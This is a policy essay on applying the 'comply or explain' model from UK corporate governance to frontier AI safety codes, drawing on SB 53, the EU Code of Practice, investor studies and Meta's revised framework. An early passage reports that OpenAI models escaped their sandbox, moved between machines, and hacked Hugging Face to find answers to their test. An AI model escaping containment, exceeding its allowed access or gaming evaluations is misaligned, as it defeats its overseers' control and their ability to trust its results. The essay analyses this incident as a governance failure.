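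It is hard to show that a company has broken an ambiguous promise, and under SB 53 the company that writes the promise is also the first to interpret it. With a common code, the body that wrote a provision could publish guidance on its meaning, so developers would know before a release whether they had to report a departure from it.

A more serious test came that summer, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The company had been measuring the models' hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in the sandbox's only outside link, an internal service that fetched software. They then moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for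 the answers to their test.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. A state official said at the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", and KQED points out that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. California's Attorney General has since announced an investigation.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published weeks before the escape, stated, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Egress means outgoing connections. The statement may well have been true, since the sandbox existed and its connections were restricted, but readers could not tell from it how well the sandbox would hold. In a letter released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general later complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was secure.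 The coalition alleged possible breaches of consumer protection and privacy law, rather than of SB 53, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed in its framework to share such results. Anyone could see that the card was missing, unlike the weakness in OpenAI's sandbox, which nobody could have discovered by reading published documents.

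### One commitment in three wordings

The table compares what three developers wrote about outside experts. Under the EU Code of Practice, these experts should normally get at least twenty business days with a new model. OpenAI's wording comes from its framework and from *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), its July account of how it meets the Code. The other two companies' wording comes from quotations in Stelling and colleagues' work.

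| Developer | Specific | General | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May and July 2026 | Possible uses of experts, such as stress-testing safeguards when a model nears a new risk tier | It "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Which models outsiders must test, for how long, and who counts as independent |
| xAI, August 2025 | Outside testers and government agencies may receive unredacted versions of its publications | It "may" share them | Any commitment to outside testing of safeguards |
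| Anthropic, May 2025 | An outside review of its compliance about once a year, limited to procedure | It will "solicit input" on its tests of capabilities and safeguards | A firm commitment to outside testing, or to outside review of whether safeguards work |

Anthropic's current policy goes further. Its section on external review covers how reviewers are chosen, what access they get and what their reviews contain. But none of the wordings in the table would let a reader tell whether a particular model had met the EU measure. To show that, a developer would have to name the model and the evaluators and say how many days the evaluators had.

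Much of OpenAI's July account would apply to any large developer, such as the statement that the company's frameworks "help translate responsible AI principles into practical decisions". OpenAI writes that it endorsed the Code and lists steps it has taken, including bringing outside experts into testing, but it does not go through the Code's measures or say whether it departs from any. The AI Office may know more, since the public framework is only a summary of the one OpenAI maintains under the Code.

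OpenAI's practice is probably better than its wording suggests. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised its outside testing and ranked it first for risk assessment. It was the only company to disclose how that testing related to internal use of its models. The outside testers had finished "only after some period of broad internal use". The July account leaves out this detail, which is the kind a comply-or-explain statement should bring out, because a reader can then ask why staff were using the model widely before the tests were complete.

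### Why AI explanations are harder to write and judge

The vagueness is partly due to the difficulty of measuring AI safety. Investors can count the years a chair has spent on the board, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a model could deceive its developer. OpenAI told Nolan that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. Tests can also miss abilities that better tools later bring out. OpenAI therefore treats a single test result as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

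Developers can still explain their choices when the science is unsettled. OpenAI's framework sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control, but not for harmful manipulation, which the EU Code also treats as a systemic risk. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release may work better against manipulation than testing it beforehand. This is a real argument and offers an alternative, but under the FRC's criteria it should also discuss the harm people might suffer before monitoring detected the manipulation, and give a date by which OpenAI expects to have a better method. OpenAI could have done both without any scientific advance.

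Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to disclosure in AI than in corporate governance. A rival could gain a lot from learning why a recommended test does not suit a new kind of model, but little from learning why a company kept its board chair. In the transparency index, companies disclosed least about their training data and the computing power used in training, both of which competitors would like to know.

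Companies so rarely disclose how they protect their model weights that the Future of Life Institute did not try to grade them on it. Yet Amazon devoted nearly three pages of its framework to security measures, including the encryption standards it uses, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 74%. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored zero. Developers can evidently publish a lot about security, though perhaps not the weaknesses that a fully candid explanation would include.

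Finally, models change faster than boards do. A developer releases several models a year and may keep changing each one through further training or new tools. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and does not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Safety policies change quickly too. Anthropic's had reached version 3.2 by the end of April, about two months after version 3.0.

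An annual statement could therefore describe a model the developer had already replaced, tested under a policy it had already rewritten. Requiring a statement with each major release, and an update whenever an answer changed, would be more useful. This would add to the burden that supporters of voluntary codes already complain about, although developers could reuse any unchanged answers.

### Common templates and confidential annexes

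Supporters of a reporting duty can reply that better forms would ease several of these problems. Some evidence already suggests that developers become more specific when the law is specific. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use that threshold in the frameworks they wrote to comply with the law. In its separate Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI chose a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion.

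None of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied stated what probability of such a disaster it would accept, so the frameworks are not fully comparable even with a shared figure. A template could include an entry for this probability, and a developer that could not give a number would have to say so.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already written a sample framework for the EU Code, with headings for model reports, responsibility for risk, incident response and updates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that existing policies share topics such as when to run tests and how to oversee compliance. Adding a column for departures would turn the sample framework into a form like the one Shrives and Brennan proposed for British companies.

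Sensitive details could go in a confidential annex. A developer might state publicly that it had not given outside testers access to a model's weights because it considered the risk of theft too high, and that they had tested the model through a restricted connection instead. The annex would describe the weakness that worried it. The public would still learn about the departure from the code and the alternative, which is more than the EU's confidential reports allow.

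California already has parts of such a system. Developers that redact what they publish must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the full text for five years, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53* guide. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers a confidential channel for the incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use that SB 53 requires.

The Hugging Face case shows a limit of that channel, because the state receives only what the law requires developers to send. KQED observes that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to mention it. An annex tied to a specific provision on containment would at least require every developer to answer the question. But the public could not judge the confidential part of an answer, and would have to rely on officials with the time and expertise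 to read it.

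## Who judges an explanation, and what can they do?

The UK system relies on shareholders to read a company's explanation and act if they find it poor, but few seem to do so. Many investors have either insisted on full compliance or ignored governance until the share price fell. A frontier developer's shareholders would probably do even worse, because a dangerous model can hurt people who have no connection with the company, and because founders may control the votes. Regulators, outside reviewers and large customers could each do part of the job, but if a regulator can overrule a full and honest explanation, the system is no longer comply-or-explain.

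### Do investors notice a bad explanation?

If shareholders read explanations closely, share prices should reflect them. Arcot and colleagues tested this on the 245 large companies in their study. Each year they formed one portfolio of companies that complied fully or gave specific reasons for departing from the code, and another of companies that departed and gave a general reason or none. The first portfolio returned about 5% a year more than the second. When two of the researchers compared companies of similar size and with similar ratios of book value to market value, the gap exceeded 12% a year and was statistically significant.

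The quality of explanations seemed to matter more than compliance. Companies that gave specific reasons for departing from the code earned about as much as those that complied, and compliers as a group did not do significantly better than non-compliers. The researchers concluded that a poor explanation could be a sign of a badly run company, and that investors had not fully noticed. If they had, they would have bought shares in the companies with good explanations and sold shares in those with poor ones until the gap in returns closed.

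A gap of 12% a year is suspiciously large, though. The researchers did not control for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising, and they acknowledged it was likely to matter. They also picked companies that were in the FTSE 350 at the end of 2003 and looked back to 1998, so their sample left out companies that had failed or shrunk in the meantime, which could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

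*The UK Code of Corporate Governance* (2008), a Cranfield research paper, found that FTSE 350 companies that complied more fully had higher shareholder returns between 2000 and 2003, and concluded that compliance was the cause. But cause and effect are hard to separate because, as Reddy points out in *Thinking Outside the Box*, a successful company may feel freer to depart from the code, while a struggling one may comply in full to protect itself from criticism. The evidence on returns is therefore too weak to show that good explanations make a company more valuable.

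Companies repeated weak reasons for years without apparent penalty, which is the better evidence of shareholder indifference. In a 2005 letter to the *Financial Times*, which Arcot and colleagues quote, the chairman of the publisher Informa complained that some shareholder organisations "at best ignored" explanations. The researchers doubted that large shareholders had heard better reasons in private, because a company could publish a convincing reason at almost no extra cost, and telling only some shareholders carries legal risks.

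### Investors' patience depends on the share price

MacNeil and Li (2006), in *"Comply or Explain"*, studied FTSE 100 companies that repeatedly departed from the code. They asked whether investors weighed each company's alternative on its merits or simply looked at its share price. They found a "prima facie link" between share performance and investors' tolerance of departures. This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, but other researchers describe the same pattern, which Reddy reports is known as "comply or perform".

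The supermarket group Morrison fits the pattern. Until July 2004 its shares kept pace with the market, and shareholders apparently did not object to a board with no outside directors. Then, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history and three more soon afterwards. Over the next year its shares fell nearly 40% behind the FTSE 100. Under pressure from shareholders, the company appointed its first outside director in March 2005 and four more by September.

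Shareholders who wait for bad results before challenging a company mostly hurt themselves. At a frontier developer, the equivalent of Morrison's profit warning could be an accident that hurts other people. Before such an accident, investors in a fast-growing developer would have little reason to ask why only its own staff tested its models.

Some investors make the opposite mistake and reject any departure from the code, whatever the reason. In 2008 the retailer Marks and Spencer combined the roles of chairman and chief executive. The head of Legal & General Investment Management, a significant shareholder, said the company should not be explaining itself: "They should be complying." Reddy cites this as an example of "comply or breach", in which shareholders treat the code as a set of fixed rules. Neither kind of investor gives a company much reason to write a better explanation.

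### Why investors leave the reading to others

Reading explanations takes a lot of time. Reddy reports that the average FTSE 350 annual report ran to 170 pages in 2017, of which 104 were narrative rather than financial statements. A fund manager with hundreds of holdings cannot study them all. Investors also face a free-rider problem, because one that challenges a weak explanation pays the whole cost, while every other shareholder benefits from any improvement.

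Changes in ownership have made this worse, according to Guy Jubb, a former head of governance at the fund manager Standard Life Investments, in the Institute of Directors article *From principles to prosperity*. Between 1990 and 2020, British insurers' and pension funds' share of UK listed companies fell from 52% to just over 4%. Those investors could engage with the boards of companies they had chosen. The large index funds that have grown up since hold thousands of companies and have few staff to talk to each one.

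Jubb was once an "ardent supporter" of comply or explain but now considers it out of date. He proposes that companies apply and explain the Code's principles, and that auditors give reasonable assurance that the explanations are fairly presented. Reddy also wants a code of principles only, partly because the main provisions are so widely accepted that companies no longer need prompting. That argument does not apply to frontier AI, where many practices are new and developers disagree about them. Without provisions, readers would also lose the specific questions that let them compare developers.

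Officials have tried to make institutional investors more attentive through a companion code, the Stewardship Code. Savva, in *Plus Ça Change, Plus c'est la Même Chose*, says the 2026 version may contribute little because it does not address pressing problems.

Many investors rely on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at shareholder meetings. Critics say these firms tick boxes too. Reddy, citing Marc Moore's 2009 article *Whispering Sweet Nothings* among other sources, argues that the advisers rarely consider a company's circumstances or fully accept its explanations. Part of the reason is workload, because many companies hold their annual meetings in the same few weeks. In 2018, ISS, a leading adviser, recommended in one set of voting guidelines that shareholders object in principle to one person serving as both chair and chief executive. Its rival Glass Lewis was more flexible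 if the board had a senior independent director.

ISS describes its work differently. In *The FRC expects comply or explain disclosures to be "cogent" and "high-quality"* (2024), it accepts that companies can have good reasons for unusual arrangements and says its UK recommendations often depend on the "cogency and quality" of the explanation. This account includes no figures on how often a good explanation changed its advice. ISS could settle much of the argument by publishing how often it supported the company for each common departure.

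It is also unclear how much power these firms have. Reddy summarises one study in which American mutual funds that were clients of ISS consistently followed its advice, and another in which funds seemed to treat the advice as one input among several. Smaller and foreign investors may depend more on such advice. A proxy adviser for AI safety could likewise spare thousands of readers from studying a technical document, but if it worked from a checklist, developers would have little reason to write anything beyond "we comply".

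### The case for a regulator that checks explanations

Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, considered whether Britain should go on relying on shareholders or let a regulator determine whether companies comply and whether their explanations are adequate. Part of the case for a regulator is how little a dissatisfied shareholder can do:

- Small investors can sell their shares. A large one may be bound by its investment policy, or may drive down the price by selling.
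- Complaining to the board is unlikely to work unless the investor has a substantial stake or can assemble a coalition.
- Voting takes monitoring, which may not be worthwhile for a small holding.
- Suing the directors on the company's behalf requires the court's permission, which is hard to get.

Keay looked at Spain and Slovenia, where regulators had a larger role. The FRC opposed more official oversight when the European Commission consulted on it in 2011. It repeated its opposition in *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012), although it acknowledged that a study for the Commission had raised doubts about monitoring and the quality of explanations. The FRC still can't punish a company for a poor explanation.

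The objection that a regulator may know less about a business than its owners do is weaker for AI safety, because most shareholders have no special knowledge of how to test a model for dangerous abilities, while a regulator can hire people who do. A regulator may also see information that an annual report leaves out. In 2003 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, identified the dominance of Royal Bank of Scotland's chief executive as a risk. For years afterwards, Reddy notes, the bank stated in its annual reports that it complied with the provision on separating the chair from the chief executive, without discussing how it had dealt with that risk.

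### Why shareholders are weaker judges of harm to outsiders

Investors punish some kinds of misconduct. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied 40 cases between 2001 and 2011 in which the FSA or the London Stock Exchange penalised a listed company or its subsidiary. At the time, the authorities normally announced nothing until they had finished a case and set the penalty, so the news reached the market all at once. For each case, the researchers measured how far the share price moved, relative to the market, from the day before the announcement to the day after. They subtracted the fine and any compensation from the loss in the company's value and treated the remainder as damage to its reputation.

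| Who was harmed | Cases | Average share price reaction | Average change after subtracting fines and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | −2.31% |
| Outsiders | 14 | +0.24% (not significant) | +0.43% (not significant) |

Companies that had harmed their customers or investors, for example by mis-selling a financial product, lost far more in reputation than they paid in penalties. Share prices did not fall when a company had harmed outsiders, for example through weak controls on money laundering. The researchers' explanation is that cheated customers and investors will demand better terms or take their business elsewhere, while outsiders have no business to withdraw.

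Fourteen cases is a small number, and some of the offences against outsiders, such as failing to report share trades properly, may have done too little visible harm for investors to react. But the average fine was larger as a share of company value in the cases involving outsiders, so the authorities do not seem to have considered them trivial. Armour and colleagues also cite earlier research, mostly American, that found the same result.

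A serious AI accident could cost shareholders much more than these cases did, through lawsuits or a ban on the product. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, and a large enough disaster would harm everyone else far more. Selling shares protects an investor from a fall in their price but not from the disaster itself. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

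Index funds are a partial exception. They own shares in most large companies, so they would lose money if one developer's model damaged many of the others. In principle, this gives them a reason to care about harm to outsiders. But Jubb thinks these investors struggle to engage with individual boards. Their financial interest also covers only harm that lowers share prices, which excludes injuries or deaths that don't affect the market.

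### Who could judge a frontier developer's explanation?

An AI code could have several audiences. They differ in what they stand to lose, what they can understand and what they can do about a bad explanation.

| Judge | What it loses if safety fails | What it can understand | Its sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Some or all of their investment, but perhaps little if only outsiders suffer | Financial risk; few can assess model tests | Selling or voting, though founders may outvote them |
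| Business customers | Data, working systems and their own customers' trust | Security and reliability, more than catastrophic risk | Moving to another developer |
| Insurers | Claims, up to the limit of the policy | Past losses, of which frontier AI has few | Higher premiums, exclusions or refusal of cover |
| Government buyers | Public services, national security and political support | A lot, if they have their own testing staff | Contract terms or cancellation |
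| Regulators | Public trust, but not money | Whatever the law lets them see and their staff can analyse | Questions, public criticism and legal penalties |
| Outside reviewers | Reputation if too lenient, and clients if too strict | Internal records, within the agreed scope | An unfavourable report |

**Shareholders** can now buy into most of the large American developers. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, issued its prospectus in June 2026, and Anthropic published its own in October for a share sale on Nasdaq. OpenAI said in June that it had filed confidentially for a listing but had not decided when to go ahead, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

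A stock market listing does not give outside investors control of Anthropic. Its public shareholders hold Class A shares, which can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes on most matters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1%. Another single share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, elect a majority of the board. In its filing, Anthropic told Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

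Lichtenberg's figures imply that the co-founders' own Class A shares are about a tenth of the company, so they can outvote people who own most of it. But if most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share follows the public vote, and it disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Until then, public shareholders can't vote out directors who explain themselves badly, as the UK model assumes they can.

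The trust might be a better judge, because it can replace most of the board and has no financial interest in the shares it votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is unconvinced. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Shareholders also have a lot to read. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic's would take most people several hours to read, and Mowshowitz describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate. A safety explanation would need to be separate and short for investors to notice it.

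**Business customers** have more leverage, because developers compete for their money and they can often switch. They also suffer directly if a model leaks their data or damages their systems. Armour and colleagues' results suggest that harming customers lowers a company's share price, which would get the attention of even inattentive investors. A bank choosing a model could ask for the developer's compliance statement and reject one that contained nothing useful about security.

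But customers would mostly judge what affects them. A bank has little commercial reason to care whether a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Some customers would also prefer an earlier release to longer outside testing.

**Insurers** that expected to pay for accidents could, in theory, charge more to a developer that could not justify its departures from the code. This works only where the law makes the developer pay for the harm, since an insurer has no reason to charge for harm it will not have to cover. Insurers also have little record of past losses from frontier models, and they can exclude the largest risks from a policy. A rich developer may not need insurance. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, so it could bear many losses itself.

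**Government buyers** can write conditions into contracts, and some governments have staff who test frontier models, so they may understand an explanation better than any other customer. But a department buying AI for its own use may care more about what a model can do than about how carefully the developer tested it. Officials can also use purchasing power to settle other disputes. In August 2026, according to AllMind, a federal court ruled that the Department of War's supply-chain designation against Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. A government that judged explanations through its purchasing would need to publish its criteria so that developers could tell a safety objection from a political one.

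**Regulators** are the only judges on the list whose job is to protect outsiders. They can also demand information that the public never sees. But they lose no money when they misjudge an explanation, and they may have too few staff to assess it properly. Publishing developers' explanations would help with both problems, because researchers and journalists could point out what the regulator had missed.

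### Outside review of the facts

Before anyone can judge an explanation, someone has to check whether it is true. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that an independent reviewer check whether a developer follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews. Under a common code, the reviewer could check each claim of compliance and the facts behind each departure. If a developer said that its own staff, rather than outsiders, had tested a model, the reviewer could confirm when they ran the tests and whether managers saw the results before release.

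Reviews may improve behaviour as well as reporting. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior managers. But some may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a successful release. Anonymous surveys and private interviews could help.

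No single kind of firm is well suited to reviewing compliance. The four largest accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets but have little experience of frontier AI. Specialists such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but had not carried out compliance reviews when Homewood and colleagues wrote their paper. The paper therefore suggests pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm for a more ambitious review, though this would cost more and could make it unclear who was responsible for a mistake.

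The reviewer's independence is a harder problem. There are few frontier developers, so a review firm, especially a small one, loses a lot of its income if it loses one as a client. The firm may also sell model evaluations or consulting to the same developer. Homewood and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer that does no other paid work for the developer. A regulator could go further and appoint the reviewer itself, with the developer paying. Without such protection, reviews could become as routine as British auditors' checks on the code.

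Reviewers create security risks too. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, a person at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's customer data. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting each reviewer's access and recording which files they open.

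Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance, whether the developer did what it said, from adequacy, whether that was enough to control the risk. Even a perfect compliance review would leave the main judgement, adequacy, to someone else. A reviewer could confirm every fact in the in-house tester's explanation without deciding whether in-house testing was good enough. The same limit may apply to the audits that Illinois and the White House accord call for, depending on what the auditors have to examine. Readers would still gain a lot from a compliance review, since they could argue about the reasons without first wondering whether the facts were true, but only if the developer published the result. Some of the options in the paper involve no public disclosure.

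### Liability for false statements

The threat of a penalty or a lawsuit could also make explanations more truthful. It would work better for claims that someone can check, such as the number of days that outside testers had with a model, than for opinions. If a developer wrote "we consider our internal testing sufficient", it would be hard to prove wrong unless its own records showed that nobody there believed it.

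Countries differ in how much they rely on private lawsuits. Armour and colleagues describe shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements as practically non-existent in Britain, where the rules on funding and group claims discourage them. American shareholders sue much more often, so a listed American developer already has some reason to be careful about what it says. But these lawsuits generally compensate investors for losses on their shares, not accident victims.

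Liability can also make honest companies say less. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review may help prove negligence in court if it shows that a developer knew about a possible harm and did not respond properly. Lawyers would have a reason to keep the review narrow and the explanation vague. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by punishing a false claim of compliance much more heavily than a minor error in a candid account of a departure. They could also bar courts from treating a departure, by itself, as proof of negligence. Both steps would rightly leave careless developers open to liability.

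### When a power to reject becomes a mandate

A regulator could send back an inadequate explanation rather than wait for others to react to it. If the developer that tests in-house explained its departure from the code in two sentences, for example, the regulator might return the explanation because it leaves out who did the testing or what risks the arrangement carries. This would still be comply or explain, since the developer could keep testing in-house once it had supplied the missing details.

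The regulator might then read the full explanation and publish an opinion that the reasons were weak. This would put pressure on the developer and give customers and journalists an expert view, but the developer could still continue its practice. If the regulator could order outside testing, or block the release until it happened, the provision would be compulsory for that developer. **Comply-or-explain becomes a mandate when a developer that has explained itself fully and honestly must still change its practice.** The EU's system is already a mandate in this sense, because the Commission can find a non-signatory's methods inadequate.

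Whether fines turn a comply-or-explain code into a mandatory one depends on what the fines are for. The Singapore Exchange planned to use new powers against companies that failed to "comply or explain" properly, including fines and denial of access to the market, according to the Singapore Institute of Directors (SID). It also hired the accounting firm KPMG to examine the annual reports of more than 550 companies. Some observers complained that the Exchange was moving to "comply or face the music". They were right if it fined companies for giving reasons it disliked, but not if it was only enforcing the duty to explain by fining companies that left out reasons.

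In practice the distinction is hard to maintain. One of the FRC's five criteria for a good explanation is persuasiveness. A regulator with the power to reject unpersuasive explanations could keep returning them until the developer gave up and complied, without ever issuing an order. To preserve the freedom to depart from the code, a law would therefore have to limit rejection to specific omissions or factual errors, and let the developer appeal. The regulator could still say it was unpersuaded, but that opinion would have no legal force.

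Some critics would accept binding rules. MacNeil and Li concluded that writers had overstated the benefits of the code's flexibility, and that Britain could absorb the code into ordinary company law. Keay refers to Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's "enforcement pyramid", in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to penalties only if a company persists. An AI regulator could likewise start by asking for better explanations, while keeping the power to overrule them for the most dangerous departures. That might protect outsiders better than any of the other judges could, but developers would then be under a binding rule for those departures, and lawmakers should make that explicit in the law.

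## Would a duty to report change developers that refuse to sign?

A duty to report would probably make developers that refuse to sign a code disclose more. It would change what they do only if someone rewards better answers or punishes worse ones. The most informative case so far is Meta, which declined to sign the EU Code of Practice. Meta rewrote its safety framework in April 2026, after California's reporting law took effect and before EU enforcement began, and in places the new text uses wording from both. There is much less public evidence of change at xAI and the Chinese developers. A duty would also have to apply to these companies and, in the United States, survive a court challenge.

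### Why silence should look bad

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom found that when buyers know a seller may be holding something back, nearly every seller will disclose what it knows, even if no law requires it. Buyers treat silence as bad news, so any seller that is better than buyers suspect has a reason to disclose.

Suppose four developers have safety scores of 90, 60, 30 and 10 out of 100. Each can prove its score at no cost or stay silent. Customers value a silent developer at the average score of all the silent ones.

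| Round | Scores of the silent developers | Value customers put on each | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 60, 30, 10 | 47.5 | 90 and 60 |
| 2 | 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | Nobody |

The two best developers disclose first because both are worth more than 47.5. Customers then know that the remaining two average 20, so the developer with a score of 30 discloses as well. The last one gains nothing from silence, since customers can work out its score. Economists call this "unravelling".

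If AI developers behaved like this, a reporting duty would add almost nothing. But the result depends on assumptions that often fail.

One condition is that developers can prove their scores. If the least safe developer can claim a score of 90 and nobody can check, customers will ignore every claim and value all four developers at 47.5. The safest developer then loses 42.5 points and the least safe gains 37.5.

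Disclosure also takes staff time and can expose trade secrets or lead to lawsuits. Suppose these drawbacks take 15 points off the value of disclosing. The developer with a score of 60 still discloses, because it keeps 45, more than the 33.3 it would get in a silent group of three. The one with 30 would keep only 15, so it stays silent and is valued at 20. If the drawbacks took off 30 points, only the best developer would disclose, and the silent group would include the one with a score of 60. A fairly safe developer can therefore refuse to disclose because it has a lot to lose by disclosing.

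Finally, customers have to notice the silence. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the customers don't consider what a silent developer might be hiding and value that developer at 47.5, the average score of all four. The other half value it at 20. Customers then value a silent developer at 33.75 on average, so the developer with a score of 30 says nothing. It would disclose only if more than about 64% of customers noticed the silence.

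A legal duty solves part of this problem. When disclosure takes 15 points from a developer, a duty makes the two silent developers answer, and customers can tell the developer at 30 from the one at 10. Both developers end up worse off because each loses those points, so both, including the safer one, have reason to lobby against the duty. Penalties for false statements make claims more believable. A common list of questions makes missing answers easier to spot, though a law can't make customers read the list.

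So far the scores have been fixed, so no developer has become safer. Now suppose that the worst developer could raise its score from 10 to 30 by spending the equivalent of 12 points. If it stays silent, customers cannot see the improvement, so it would spend 12 and gain nothing. If it has to report, it would gain 20, which is more than it spends, so it would make the improvement. But if the improvement cost 25, the developer would report its score of 10 and not improve.

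The developer that tests only with its own staff faces the same calculation. Outside testing might delay each release by twenty business days, the period the EU Code recommends. A duty to report would lead it to accept that delay only if customers, investors or officials cared enough about what it reported.

### Morrison reported its failings for years

When nobody reacts to disclosure, a company can depart from a code and barely explain why, as the supermarket group Morrison did. In its 2004 statement, quoted by Arcot and colleagues, it told shareholders that it had no outside directors, no audit committee and no formal pay committee. Its nomination committee consisted of the chairman and the managing directors. Its explanation was that the directors were "mindful" of the code's provisions and regularly reviewed the situation.

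In the model's terms, Morrison had disclosed a score of 10, and the market had not marked it down. Its board changed only after the profit warnings that followed the Safeway takeover. David Jones joined as the first outside director in March 2005. At the annual meeting that May, the company admitted it could not forecast its financial position for the coming year, and shareholders pressed harder. The chief executive, Bob Stott, resigned, and Sir Ken Morrison gave up his operational role.

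Arcot and colleagues attribute the change to shareholder pressure after bad results, and they think the case is typical. In their view, a flexible code gives shareholders little incentive to step in before performance suffers.

Reporting may still have played a small part. Once shareholders wanted change, the code gave them a list of what a normal board should have, and Morrison's own reports showed what was missing, so nobody had to investigate. A stricter version of the code also came into force in November 2004, between the first profit warning and the first appointment, and may have added to the pressure. But Morrison had departed from most of the earlier version the whole time it was in force, so the code alone was evidently not enough to make the company change.

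### What Meta did after declining the EU Code

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. By refusing, Meta gave up the lighter scrutiny and smaller fines that signatories could expect, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

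At the time, its safety framework fell well short of the Code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) pointed out that the framework omitted the risk of losing control of a model. A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute found that it did not specify which leaders would decide on a release, mentioned no audits, and gave staff no protected way to report problems.

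On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced that document with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new version:

- covers loss of control, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons
- names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people who decide on releases
- promises confidential and, if staff prefer, anonymous reporting of breaches, with protection against retaliation
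- commits Meta to publishing a safety report with each major release, including what access outside evaluators had
- gives examples of measurable limits, such as a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty.

Meta published its first report under the framework, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, at about the same time. The report covers loss of control, so the change went beyond the wording of a policy.

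All of this came after the EU Act's duties began to apply but before the Commission could enforce them, and three months after California's SB 53 took effect. Meta attributed the new framework to its models' growing capabilities in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which does not mention any law.

The text suggests that the law mattered too. Meta's staff may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that also appears in the passages of SB 53 quoted by Kodama and Chen. Under both texts, a person who reports a problem should get regular updates on it. Meta will send the authorities summaries of the risks from using its models internally, as California requires. One of Meta's two tests for a frontier model is California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

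Meta also seems to have borrowed from the Code it refused to sign. Under the Code, people responsible for risk should have adequate "human, financial and computational resources", and Meta promises its Director of Alignment and Risk the same three kinds of resources. Meta has also added a change log, which signatories are supposed to keep.

Meta's reporting under SB 53 is the best evidence so far that a public reporting duty can change the behavior of a developer that refuses to sign a voluntary code. The law applies to Meta whether or not the company signs a code, and three months after it took effect, Meta was reporting much more. Shared wording does not prove that the law caused this, since Meta's rivals had already published similar policies and its lawyers may have written existing plans in legal language.

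SB 53 moved Meta only part of the way toward the Code. Meta works with outside experts "where appropriate", while the Code calls for independent evaluators for most new models. Meta's framework covers three risk areas but omits harmful manipulation, which the Code covers and SB 53 does not. A comply-or-explain rule based on the Code would have required Meta to explain both departures.

Meta also loosened the language on its most dangerous models. In the 2025 version, the response to a model at the "critical" risk level was "Stop", and at the "high" level it was "Do not release". These are now "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". However, the threshold for both levels is now lower, because a model only has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe rather than "uniquely enable" one.

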